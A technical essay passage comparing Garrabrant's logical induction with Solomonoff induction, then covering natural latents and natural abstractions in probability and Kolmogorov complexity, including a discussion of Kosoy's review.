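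The definition has three parts. A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ … Dₙ might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. A market is a computable sequence of prices, where Pₙ(φ) is the price on day n of a share that pays $1 if the sentence φ is true. A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day, and each strategy gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day. A trader is efficient if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

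Because the truth of some sentences may still be unknown on day n, a trader's holdings are valued under every plausible assignment of truth values. An assignment is plausible on day n if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and the assignments plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. A market that no efficient trader exploits satisfies the logical induction criterion and is called a logical inductor.

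A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but can settle neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, every plausible assignment makes at least one of the two sentences true, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader could repeat the purchase without limit.

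The criterion therefore requires market prices to eventually reflect any pattern that an efficient trader could profit from. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA can prove this only one input at a time, by running the program. A trader could buy a share in "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" whenever its price on day n is below 99 cents, and wait for the proof before buying another. This would earn at least a cent each time, so after some day the price of the nth sentence on day n must stay above 99 cents, even if its proof would take thousands of years to find. Similarly, if no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth such digit is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.

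### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and his co-authors prove by construction that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Each day, their algorithm simulates more traders and chooses prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing.

1. It lists the efficient traders by going through all pairs of a Turing machine and a polynomial. If a machine does not produce a valid strategy within the number of steps its polynomial allows, it makes no trade that day.
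2. It gives each trader a budget of b dollars, for b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The budget scales down any trade that could cost the trader more than b dollars in total under a plausible assignment.
3. It combines the trades into a single "trading firm", in which trader number k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). Trader k joins on day k, so only finitely many traders are active at a time.
4. It searches for prices at which the firm's trades on day n would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. It publishes them as the day's prices.

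The last step relies on a rule that raises the price of anything the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of anything it wants to sell. Because the firm's trades change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain. The algorithm looks for rational prices close enough to these.

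For example, suppose one trader buys 0.8 − p shares of a sentence at price p, and another, with half the weight, buys 0.2 − p. (A negative number means selling.) The firm's demand is (0.8 − p) + ½(0.2 − p) = 0.9 − 1.5p, which is zero at p = 0.6. The market price is therefore 0.6, the average of 0.8 and 0.2 weighted two to one.

We can also work out how much any one trader can gain. The firm's gains over all days add up to less than $1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The budgets limit its possible losses to Σ b · 2^(−k−b), summed over all k and b, which is $2. If trader k with budget b gains G dollars, the firm therefore gains at least 2^(−k−b) G − 2. This must be less than 1, so

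G < 3 · 2^(k+b)

Trader 20 with a budget of $1 can gain at most about $6.3 million. Every trader's gains are limited, so the prices satisfy the criterion.

### Traders compared with hypotheses

The universal prior similarly limits a gambler's gains. Suppose a gambler believes hypothesis νᵢ and bets on each bit at the odds set by the mixture ξ, dividing all their money according to νᵢ's probabilities. After the data x, their money has multiplied by νᵢ(x)/ξ(x). By dominance, this factor is at most 1/wᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of νᵢ in the mixture. The loss bound is the logarithm of this limit.

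| | Universal mixture | Garrabrant's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Lower semicomputable semimeasures | Polynomial-time traders |
| What a member contributes | A probability for every string | Orders for any sentences it chooses |
| Weight | wᵢ, often 2^(−K(i)) | 2^(−k−b) for trader k with budget b |
| How members combine | Weighted average | Prices at which the weighted trades gain almost nothing |
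| Limit on a member's success | Multiplies its money by at most 1/wᵢ | Gains less than 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars |

The trading firm's weights have little to do with simplicity. Trader number one million has a total weight of 2^(−1,000,000), but its weight would be far larger if each trader i were weighted by 2^(−K(i)), because K(1,000,000) is only a few dozen bits, plus a constant that depends on the machine. Simplicity weights aren't necessary for the universal prior either, since dominance requires only that the weights be positive.

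The time limit makes it possible to list the traders. As *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, no algorithm can filter out the semimeasures that lose probability, so Solomonoff's mixture has to include them. The market algorithm avoids this problem by cutting off each machine after a known number of steps and treating a failure as "no trade".

Traders also differ from the hypotheses in Solomonoff's mixture in that they don't have to assign a probability to every bit. A trader can trade solely on the fact that φ and "not not φ" should have the same price. *Bounded Oracle Induction* narrows the gap by rebuilding the algorithm with a bounded version of the reflective oracle, so that both trades and market prices are probability measures over bit strings. This way of valuing trades is equivalent to the original, apart from one extra restriction on how much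 a trade can lose. Traders still do not have to report their true beliefs, because the betting game rewards them for moving the market's probabilities in the right direction.

### What the prices settle on

A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges to a limit, P∞(φ). If it did not, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. "Logical Induction" also proves that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. These prices give every theorem a probability of 1 and every refutable sentence 0, and spread probability over all the consistent ways of settling the other sentences.

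The theorems in section 4.6 of *Logical Induction* that connect logical induction to the universal prior concern these limits. They have to, because a logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if we change its prices on finitely many days, for example by setting every price to zero on the 23rd day.

Let Γ be the consistent theory whose theorems the deductive process lists. Non-dogmatism means that the limit is never certain without a proof:

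P∞(φ) < 1 if Γ does not prove φ, and P∞(φ) > 0 if Γ does not refute φ

The proof uses a trader who starts with $1. The trader spends 50 cents on a share of φ when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price fell towards zero, the trader would buy unlimited shares for at most $1 in total. Since Γ does not refute φ, each share is worth $1 in some plausible assignment, so the trader would exploit the market.

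Non-dogmatism also has a drawback. An inductor over PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a universal claim should approach certainty about the claim itself. Logical inductors cannot meet this requirement, and neither can any other computable process that converges to fully consistent beliefs.

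A stronger version covers infinitely many axioms at once. For any computable list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that is consistent with Γ, there is a number ε > 0 such that P∞(φₙ) ≥ ε for every n. If φₙ is the conjunction of the first n axioms of set theory, the limit gives positive probability to all the axioms being true together. If each axiom instead had an independent probability of 1/2, the probability that all of them are true would be zero.

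The Occam bound shows how the limit depends on complexity. There is a fixed constant C > 0 such that, for every sentence φ,

P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)) if Γ does not refute φ

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)) if Γ does not prove φ

Here κ(φ) is the prefix complexity of φ, the length of the shortest prefix that makes a fixed universal machine output φ. The proof requires the sum of 2^(−κ(φ)) over all sentences to be at most 1, which holds when programs are self-delimiting. For each k, the proof constructs a trader that buys up to k + 1 shares of any sentence priced below 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1). This trader spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) on each sentence, so it spends at most $1 in total. If no constant C worked, then for every k some such trader would hold k + 1 shares of a sentence that might still be true, and a combination of these traders would exploit the market.

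The bound holds for every logical inductor, although simplicity is not part of the criterion. The preference for simple sentences arises because efficient traders would profit if it were absent. Changing the universal machine changes only C.

### Dominance over the universal prior

To compare an inductor with a sequence predictor, add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language, each standing for a statement about which Γ has no axioms. For a bit string σ, let P∞(σ) be the limiting price of the sentence that b₁, b₂ and so on match the bits of σ. For the string 01, this is the price of "not b₁, and b₂". Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that for some constant C > 0,

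P∞(σ) ≥ C · M(σ), for every string σ

The limit therefore dominates the universal prior. Its log loss on any sequence exceeds M's by at most log₂(1/C) bits, for example 50 bits if C is 2^(−50). M's loss bounds against every hypothesis in Solomonoff's class therefore hold for the limit too, with log₂(1/C) bits added. The proof shows that C exists but does not give its value.

This result alone does not set logical induction apart. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* notes that Solomonoff's normalization, which redistributes the probability that M loses, never lowers a string's probability below its value under M. The normalized prior therefore also dominates M, and it is limit-computable too.

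The dominance of the inductor's limit P∞ over M is also strict, meaning that M does not dominate P∞. For every constant C, there is a string σ with P∞(σ) > C · M(σ), so M's loss can exceed that of P∞ by any number of bits.

The proof uses infinite strings with one bit for each machine. If a machine prints 0 or 1 and stops when given the input 0, its bit must match what it prints. The other bits can be anything. No program can print such a string, but a program can list the requirements by running all the machines and adding "bit 57 is 1" when machine 57 prints a 1 and stops. The list is consistent, so P∞ gives positive probability to all the requirements holding together. M gives this event probability zero, because otherwise we could use approximations to M to compute one of these strings, by choosing the bit with most of the weight at each position.

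On any single computable sequence, the inductor's advantage over M is limited. If a 100-bit program prints the sequence, M gives every prefix of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100). P∞ can give a prefix a probability of at most 1, so its advantage is at most 100 bits. The advantage is unlimited only on sequences that no program can print, including complete lists of answers to mathematical questions.

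The universal prior M gives probability zero to the set of complete extensions of PA, which settle every sentence consistently, while P∞ gives this set positive probability. This is a further problem for using M on mathematics, because if we condition M on one more axiom of PA each day, the joint probability of the axioms so far tends to zero and the conditional probabilities may behave badly. Conditioning a logical inductor on the axioms in the same way produces a logical inductor for PA.

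### Putnam's argument and the missing rate

A computable process can have such a limit because the limit is not computable. A program can calculate the prices on any given day, but P∞ is only limit-computable, so nobody can tell from the prices when they have settled. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) covers which classes of semimeasures contain a member that dominates another class. M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so if a program could approach P∞ from below, M would dominate P∞, which the strict dominance theorem rules out.

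Putnam's theorem, that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, therefore does not apply to P∞. It does apply to anyone who uses the prices of day n to predict bit n. We can express his construction as a sentence χₙ, "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a buyer gains. Otherwise the sentence is false and a seller gains. A logical inductor's price for χₙ on day n approaches 50 cents, which is possible because traders cannot react to arbitrarily small differences in price. The inductor then loses about one bit on each of these sentences, and no computable predictor can do better against Putnam's construction.

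The dominance theorem does not directly help on any particular day. The algorithm gives a non-zero price to only finitely many sentences each day, so on day one million nearly all long strings still have a price of zero, and the log loss is infinite if one of them turns out to be correct.

Nor can any program calculate how long to wait. Suppose a computable function gave, for each theorem φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable by running two searches:

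1. Look for a proof of the sentence.
2. Look for a margin ε and a day after the promised one on which the price is at or below 1 − ε.

If the sentence is provable, only the search for a proof succeeds. If it is not, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below 1, so the search through the prices eventually succeeds. But no program can decide provability for a theory like PA, so the function cannot exist.

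The limit on each trader's gains does not provide a useful convergence rate either. A trader that profits from underpriced theorems must hold its shares until the proofs arrive, and its budget keeps it from buying many more in the meantime. If a proof takes a million days, the market could misprice similar theorems every day until then and lose very little to this trader. Garrabrant and his co-authors call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" and recommend comparing the algorithm with Solomonoff's theory rather than with practical methods.

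### Whether computability is the real difference

Kosoy has argued that Solomonoff induction and logical induction each have computable and uncomputable versions, objecting to the common contrast between them, which calls the first uncomputable and the second computable. Limiting the length and running time of the programs in Solomonoff's mixture makes it computable. Removing the time limit on traders makes logical induction uncomputable, for much the same reason that no program can list all the computable probability distributions.

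In the discussion of Kosoy's objection, someone asked whether a market without a time limit would be trivial, since an all-knowing trader could settle every price at once. Kosoy replied that the traders would still have to be computable, as Solomonoff's hypotheses are. Even an all-knowing trader would not settle the prices in a single day, because the criterion rules out only unlimited profits.

The choice of polynomial time is also flexible. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* shows that the same market, observed only on widely spaced days, can be unexploitable by a larger class of traders, including slower ones. This works because a calculation of 2^n steps takes exponential time measured against day n, but only polynomial time measured against day 2^n.

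Kosoy's objection seems right. The usual contrast also sets the daily prices of logical induction, which are computable, against the limit of Solomonoff induction, which is not. A program can approximate M too, and cousin_it points out that logical induction is likewise a computable process that converges uncomputably slowly. A fair comparison should compare the two processes and the two limits separately. The limit of logical induction strictly dominates M. As a process, logical induction guarantees that the price of the nth theorem in an efficiently computable list is close to $1 by day n, for large n. An arbitrary scheme for approximating M has no such guarantee.

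### Which limits are possible

Different logical inductors can have different limits. This is easiest to study for universal inductors, which assign probabilities to infinite bit strings without any axioms. Take any finite set of prefixes such that every infinite string begins with exactly one of them, and any positive rational probabilities for those prefixes that add up to 1. Some universal inductor converges to exactly these probabilities. For example, the limiting probability that the first bit is 1 could be 1% for one inductor and 99% for another. The construction adds one trader with a much larger budget than the others, which buys a prefix when its price is below the chosen probability and sells when it is above.

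These inductors can therefore approximate any probability distribution as closely as we like on any finite set of questions, but not every distribution on infinitely many questions at once. If an infinite sequence is not limit-computable, every universal inductor's limit must give it probability zero, because otherwise we could recover the sequence from the limiting prices, which are limit-computable.

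Choosing an inductor is like choosing a universal machine, but the choice may matter more. Any two universal priors dominate each other, but the theorems above show only that every inductor's limit dominates M, which does not imply that two inductors' limits dominate each other. Starting with the limiting prices does not help, because some efficient trader can exploit a market that quotes them from the first day.

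### Traders in the role of malign hypotheses

A malign hypothesis predicts well until a false prediction would serve the agents in it. In the discussion of cousin_it's proposal, Garrabrant gave an example of similar behaviour that involves no agents. Suppose every even-numbered bit is 1, no program can predict the odd-numbered bits, and a Bayesian mixture includes one uncomputable hypothesis that knows all the odd-numbered bits. That hypothesis can gain weight in the mixture by predicting those bits, then use up the weight on a false prediction about an even-numbered bit.

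Suppose the new hypothesis starts with the same weight as one that correctly predicts every even-numbered bit with certainty and treats the others as coin flips. After four odd-numbered bits, the new hypothesis leads by 16 to 1. It then gives a 90% probability to the next even-numbered bit being 0, so the mixture gives this a probability of about 85%. The bit is 1, and the new hypothesis's lead falls to 1.6 to 1. Four more odd-numbered bits raise the lead to about 26 to 1, and the new hypothesis can repeat the error forever.

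In a market, a trader who knows only about the even-numbered bits could buy shares in them whenever they are too cheap, and not trade on the others. The rival's knowledge of the odd-numbered bits would not reduce these gains. Because no efficient trader can gain without limit, the prices of the even-numbered bits must approach the right values. Garrabrant adds that this still holds if the market includes further uncomputable hypotheses.

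cousin_it called this a complaint against Bayesian reasoning in general, and hesitated to accept it because any good method should be at least approximately Bayesian. Garrabrant agreed about its scope, but limited the complaint to cases where the prior gives the real world a probability of zero. He thinks logic is such a case, because no single trader can predict all of mathematics, while each can prove itself on a small part of it.

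His argument applies to patterns that recur forever, but not to a single important prediction, which is what Christiano's version of the attack targeted. This is because a logical inductor can have any prices on finitely many days.

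## Natural abstractions restated in terms of program length

The results so far concern what a reasoner predicts but don't determine how it represents the world, because two programs can make the same predictions while dividing the world into quite different parts. Researchers in the natural abstractions agenda study when minds that learn about the same world will form the same concepts. If an AI system's concepts match human ones, people might be able to find its concepts of "tree" or "person" and state goals in those terms.

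The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. In their 2023 review of the agenda, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan distinguish it from the redundant information hypothesis, one mathematical account of what those abstractions are. Word learning provides some everyday evidence for the general claim. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must mostly identify its possible meanings before they hear it. But this doesn't guarantee that two systems' concepts will match. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can agree on every testable prediction and still differ completely in their internal structure. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which a translation between two systems' concepts must exist.

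### Natural latents in probability theory

Alice and Bob are two Bayesian agents who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observable variables, X₁ and X₂. Each of them also uses a latent variable, a quantity that they do not observe but that explains how X₁ and X₂ are related. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob happens to use. Two conditions matter:

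Mediation: given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent.

Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

A natural latent meets both conditions. For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are the exact states of two distant chunks of a gas in equilibrium. We can work out the temperature very precisely from either chunk, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about one chunk from the molecules in the other. The general properties of dogs may play the same role for a collection of dogs.

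Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that satisfies mediation determines every latent that satisfies redundancy. All the information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through the mediating latent, and a redundant latent consists of information present in both. Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's.

No other latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

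The theorem tolerates errors. Let m be the average number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share given Bob's latent B, and let r be the average uncertainty about Alice's latent A that remains after seeing only one of them. The remaining uncertainty about A given B is then at most

H(A|B) ≤ m + 2r

In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so m = 0. One can nearly always infer the majority in the first batch from the second, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, most of it from coins that are close to fair. The bias therefore determines Carol's majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

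The majority result is redundant but does not mediate between the batches. Even if we know that both batches came out mostly heads, knowing the exact number of heads in one still helps a lot in predicting the number in the other. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information in total, and the majority result accounts for at most 1 of them.

An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that we can calculate from either one with the same result, which is a strong requirement. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) describes a much older result by Gács and Körner that two variables can be highly correlated yet have nothing explicit in common. They have something explicit in common only when each consists of a shared part together with something else.

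### The version for Kolmogorov complexity

*A Solomonoff inductor walks into a bar* restates these ideas in terms of program length through a story. A customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points at a picture on the menu to check, then brings what the customer expected. Both are Solomonoff inductors, and they cannot exchange enough examples to learn each other's categories from scratch. If the bartender had sorted drinks by alcohol content and the customer by colour, the customer might have asked for a blue drink and received a pink one.

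The usual theory of shortest descriptions is little help here, because it treats programs as black boxes, while the categories are inside them. The essay therefore splits each description into a shared part and a private part. The data are strings x₁, …, xₙ, one for each drink. A machine reads a shared string Λ and a private string φᵢ, and prints xᵢ. The two conditions become:

Mediation means that Λ and all the private strings together are at most ε bits longer than the shortest collection of strings from which the machine can print every xᵢ.

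Redundancy means that, for each xᵢ separately, the machine can print xᵢ from Λ and some private string that together are at most ε′ bits longer than the shortest pair from which it can print xᵢ.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. Mediation holds if Λ describes the whole dataset and each φᵢ is the number i, and redundancy holds if Λ is empty. Mediation requires Λ to include everything that two or more strings share, while redundancy excludes anything that is missing from even one string.

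Write K(x|y) for the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. The main theorem concerns a string Λ that satisfies mediation and a string Λ′ that satisfies redundancy:

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x₁, …, xₙ))

The O means "at most a constant multiple of". For data with a complexity of a million bits, the logarithm is about 20. If two reasoners each find a string that satisfies both conditions, the theorem applies in both directions, so a short program can compute either string from the other.

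The proof has three steps.

1. Mediation makes the data nearly independent given Λ. Since Λ may describe the whole dataset, the shortest collection is about as long as the shortest description of all the data together. If x₁ and x₂ still shared information that Λ lacked, both private strings would have to contain it, and the collection would be too long.
2. Redundancy makes Λ′ easy to compute from any single xᵢ. Λ′ and its private string form a nearly shortest description of xᵢ, and a string almost determines its own shortest descriptions. Given xᵢ and the length of its shortest program, we can run all programs of that length in parallel and wait for those that print xᵢ. There are few of them, so a logarithmic number of bits is enough to specify the right one.
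3. We can therefore compute Λ′ from x₁ alone and from x₂ alone. Anything in Λ′ that is missing from Λ would be information that x₁ and x₂ share even when we know Λ, and the first step leaves almost no such information.

Up to a logarithmic term, the last step uses the inequality

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ K(Λ′|x₁) + K(Λ′|x₂) + I(x₁ : x₂ | Λ)

where I(x₁ : x₂ | Λ) is the number of bits that x₁ and x₂ share given Λ. This has the same form as the bound m + 2r for random variables.

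The restatement doesn't require the customer and the bartender to agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe, as Alice and Bob had to. They need only have seen the same strings. However, the quantities involved are uncomputable. The proof doesn't use dominance, so the two inductors in the story could be any reasoners who look for nearly shortest descriptions, and they don't need to mix hypotheses or predict the next bit.

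### Counting the bits

Suppose three strings share 1,000 random bits, and each adds 200 random bits of its own. Each string is then 1,200 bits long. The shortest description of all three takes 1,000 + 3 × 200 = 1,600 bits, if we ignore logarithmic terms. The table compares several choices of Λ and gives the excess over the shortest description in brackets.

| Contents of Λ | Bits for all three strings | Most bits for any one string |
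|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,600 (2,000 too many) | 1,200 (none) |
| Half of the shared bits | 2,600 (1,000 too many) | 1,200 (none) |
| All of the shared bits | 1,600 (none) | 1,200 (none) |
| The shared bits and the first string's private bits | 1,600 (none) | 1,400 (200 too many) |
| Everything | 1,600 (none) | 1,600 (400 too many) |

Only the shared 1,000 bits satisfy both conditions. If Λ leaves out some of them, the private strings have to repeat those bits. If Λ includes private bits, using it to describe the strings that lack them makes their descriptions longer than necessary.

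Suppose the first two strings also share 100 random bits that the third lacks. The first two are then 1,300 bits long, the third is still 1,200, and the shortest description of all three takes 1,700 bits. If Λ includes the extra 100 bits, the joint description still takes 1,700 bits, but describing the third string takes 1,100 + 200 = 1,300, 100 too many. If Λ omits them, each string's description is as short as it can be, but the private parts of the first two strings both contain the extra bits, so the joint description takes 1,000 + 300 + 300 + 200 = 1,800 bits, again 100 too many. If Λ includes only some of the extra bits, the error is split between the conditions. With 40 of them in Λ, mediation fails by 60 bits and redundancy by 40.

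The theorem is still useful here because if the customer's Λ includes the extra bits and the bartender's omits them, the two disagree about only 100 bits and agree about 1,000. But if the third string lacked 900 of the shared bits instead of 100, the permitted error would be nearly as large as the latent.

This kind of partial sharing caused some confusion in the discussion of the essay. According to a footnote, a string that is natural over a set of strings is also natural over any subset of two or more. One commenter objected that a smaller set may share more information than the full set. The reply was that the full set has no natural latent in such cases, and that most sets of strings have none.

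*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* handles partial sharing with a hierarchy that runs from abstract factors, such as what kind of animal something is, down to the details of one particular animal. In the example, the 1,000 bits are at the top and the extra 100 bits are one level below. If we take the 1,000 bits as known, the extra 100 are a natural latent for the first two strings.

### Shared information without a shared string

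In the example so far, the shared information is a string that we could cut out of each data point. But some pairs share a lot of information that no string captures. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (Shen, 2011) explains a geometric case that the mathematician Andrei Muchnik discovered.

Take a plane whose coordinates come from a set of 2ⁿ numbers with suitable rules of arithmetic, known as a finite field. Choose a random line and a random point on it. Describing a point takes two coordinates, or 2n bits, and describing a line also takes 2n bits. But describing both takes only 3n bits, because once we know the line, n bits are enough to locate the point on it. So the point and the line share n bits of information.

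These n bits have no string of their own. Shen reports that for every string z,

K(z) ≤ 2K(z|point) + 2K(z|line) + O(log n)

If z is easy to compute from the point and also from the line, then z is very simple. Suppose n = 1,000 and some Λ satisfies redundancy with an error of 10 bits. Λ then contains at most about 40 bits of information, so it can barely shorten the joint description, which takes nearly 4,000 bits when 3,000 would be enough. More generally, ε + 4ε′ must be at least about 1,000, so one of the two conditions must fail by 200 bits or more.

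How close a string can come to meeting both conditions also depends on the field. Romashchenko (2025), in *Algebraic Barriers to Halving Algorithmic Information Quantities in Correlated Strings*, studies strings of about 1.5n bits that we can compute from the point and the line together, and from either one alone with about n/2 extra bits. For n = 1,000, such a string misses both conditions by about 500 bits. These strings exist if the field contains a smaller field whose size is the square root of the larger field's size, but Romashchenko proves that they do not exist if the field has a prime number of elements.

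The example of points and lines in a finite plane rules out a general theorem that some concept always expresses what two things have in common, even though nobody expects drinks to resemble those points and lines. Any argument that natural latents are widespread must therefore rely on facts about the world that produces the data.

### From one drink to many

In the simplest version of the bar example, vodka is the only drink. The customer and the bartender have both seen many shots of vodka, and each has found a natural latent for them. By the theorem, a short program turns one latent into the other. The bartender makes a new shot by combining the latent with fresh random details. The customer can describe the result almost optimally with their own latent plus some noise, so the drink is what they expected.

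With several kinds of drink, the customer and the bartender also have to agree on which drinks belong together. The essay assumes that drinks in the same category share a natural latent and that drinks in different categories share no information. This leaves only one possible division. If every two drinks that share information are linked, each connected group is a category. With eight drinks, for example, both people might find one group of four and two groups of two. The categories can also tolerate a few mistakes, because any two drinks in a group are enough to determine its latent.

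In the essay, the reasoners look for latents given everything else they know, so information they already have doesn't count as shared between categories. Without this condition, the requirement that different categories share nothing would seem far too strict. Beer and wine are both liquids that come in glasses, so a description of one helps to describe the other. If every drink's description contains the same 500 bits about glasses, every drink is linked to every other, and the whole bar is a single category. If both reasoners already know about glasses, those bits no longer count and the links disappear.

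### What the two reasoners must already share

This reply assumes that the customer and the bartender have the same background knowledge. In the three-string example, suppose the customer already knows the 1,000 shared bits and the bartender does not. Given what the customer knows, only the 200 private bits of each string remain, so the customer's natural latent is empty and the bartender's is 1,000 bits long. The essay recommends that each agent condition only on knowledge it expects the other to have. It suggests that natural latents organise most of this background knowledge too, which would let the two agree on what to condition on. This may be true, but the agents would then face the same problem at an earlier stage of learning, when they had less in common.

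The customer and the bartender also use the same universal machine. The essay allows for different machines by adding the length of a program that translates between them, the constant in the invariance theorem, to ε and ε′. If that program is 300 bits long, the essay's theorem is still informative about a latent of 100,000 bits, but it may allow two latents of 200 bits to have nothing in common. The method therefore suits categories with a lot of detail.

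The most serious assumption is that the two already agree on what the data points are. If the same three strings are divided differently, so that one new string contains the three copies of the shared bits and another contains all the private bits, the new strings have nothing in common and the natural latent is empty, even though the bits themselves are unchanged. *Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov condition* (2025) makes this objection. We want to know why people have a concept of a strawberry and not of half a strawberry joined to half a table, but the theory assumes that someone has already separated the strawberry from the table.

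Wentworth has answered a similar criticism from Jenner and colleagues by appealing to physics. Causes act locally, and he thinks this strongly favours one way of dividing the world into patches of space and time. How we describe the inside of each patch does not matter, because the choice does not change the information in it. Jenner's side was not fully convinced. Physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which seems reasonable even though every variable then depends on particles in many places.

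The 2025 essay proposes starting from several world models instead of several data points. It treats each model as a function from observations to predictions and looks for the shortest way to build all the models out of smaller functions. If the shortest construction uses one function in both Alice's model and Bob's, that function is an abstraction they share. For example, Alice and Bob might compute their beliefs about strawberries in the same way and then draw different conclusions from them. This approach doesn't require dividing the data in advance, but so far it is a definition without a theorem like the one for natural latents.

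### Kosoy's review

Kosoy reviewed the bar essay favourably. The theorem about natural latents also holds for individual strings, without any probabilities. She takes this as evidence that the concept is useful for foundational questions about agents and is not, as one could have suspected before reading the essay, a by-product of relying too heavily on Bayesian networks, the diagrams that show which variables depend on which. This seems a fair inference about the mathematics, but the result is weaker evidence about the world, because entropy and Kolmogorov complexity obey many of the same inequalities, so a result about one often has a counterpart for the other.

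She also liked the proof method, which uses an algorithmic version of Bayesian networks that was new to her. In this version, a diagram means that the joint complexity of several strings is close to the sum of each string's complexity given the strings that point to it. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) had developed such a theory in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* to infer causes from single objects instead of repeated samples.

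Her main complaint is that the essay contains no rigorous examples and no proof that natural latents of this kind exist. She suggests a construction and marks it as a guess:

1. Choose a complicated program Λ that gives an output for every input.
2. Choose long random strings φ₁, …, φₙ.
3. Let xᵢ be the output of Λ on the input φᵢ.

With high probability, she expects, Λ is a natural latent for the outputs.

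The three strings with 1,000 shared bits are an example of this, where Λ is the program "print these 1,000 bits, then copy the input". The earlier counting argument for random strings shows that both conditions hold, up to small errors, for all but about one in a million choices of the 1,600 random bits.

However, the general construction seems to need a further condition, which is that a single output is nearly always enough to recover both the program and the input. Without it, redundancy can fail. One example is a program that copies its input, except that it prints a single 0 when the input is one particular random string of 1,000 bits. The program is complicated because it has to contain that string. But random inputs will practically never match the string, so the outputs are copies of the inputs and have nothing in common, and redundancy fails by about 1,000 bits.

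Kosoy also wants to know whether the theorem carries over to efficiently computable counterparts of Kolmogorov complexity, which she has invented but not yet published. The second step of the proof is an obstacle, because it finds the shortest description of a string by running every program of the right length. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are different parts of the output of a secure pseudorandom generator. With unlimited time, we can recover the generator's 256-bit seed from either part, so the seed is a natural latent. A reasoner with realistic computing power could not recover the seed, and the two parts would look to it like unrelated random strings. A theory for such reasoners therefore could not count the seed as a natural latent.

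Finally, Kosoy doubts that information alone determines which categories people use. Some features matter more to an agent's decisions than others, and this probably affects which categories are useful. The descriptions of two kinds of mushroom may differ by only a few bits out of thousands, but if one kind is poisonous, anyone who eats mushrooms needs separate words for them. The conditions for a natural latent weight every bit equally. She thinks part of the solution might come from rate-distortion theory, which studies how to compress data when some errors are worse than others.

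### Sophistication

Kosoy also notes a resemblance to sophistication, a concept from algorithmic statistics, which studies how to separate structure from noise in a single string. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts how a shortest description of a string can be divided into two parts. One describes the string's structure, and the other picks the string out from all those with the same structure. Sophistication is the length of the structural part. A random string has high complexity but low sophistication, because it has no structure to describe. Epiplexity is based on a similar division for observers with limited computing time.

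Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, explain what makes a probability distribution P a good model of a string x. P should be simple, and x should look like a typical sample from it. They measure the second requirement by the randomness deficiency:

d(x|P) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x|P)

The model "a million fair coin flips" gives every million-bit string −log₂ P(x) = 1,000,000. The deficiency is near zero for a typical string but nearly a million for a string of zeros, so the model fits the zeros badly.

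Strings that have a good model in this sense are called stochastic. Some strings are not stochastic, but a random process with a simple description almost never produces them. Vereshchagin and Shen say that whether such strings occur in the real world is a philosophical question.

A natural latent also separates a general part from individual details, but it need not be the structural part of anything. In the three-string example, each string consists of 1,200 random bits and has almost no sophistication. Joining the strings adds little sophistication, because "three blocks that begin with the same 1,000 random bits" is a very short model of the combined string. The shared bits are noise under this model, yet they are the natural latent. The same happens whenever a simple random process produces the shared part. Sophistication therefore seems to measure something else, and any theorem that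 connects the two would need further assumptions.

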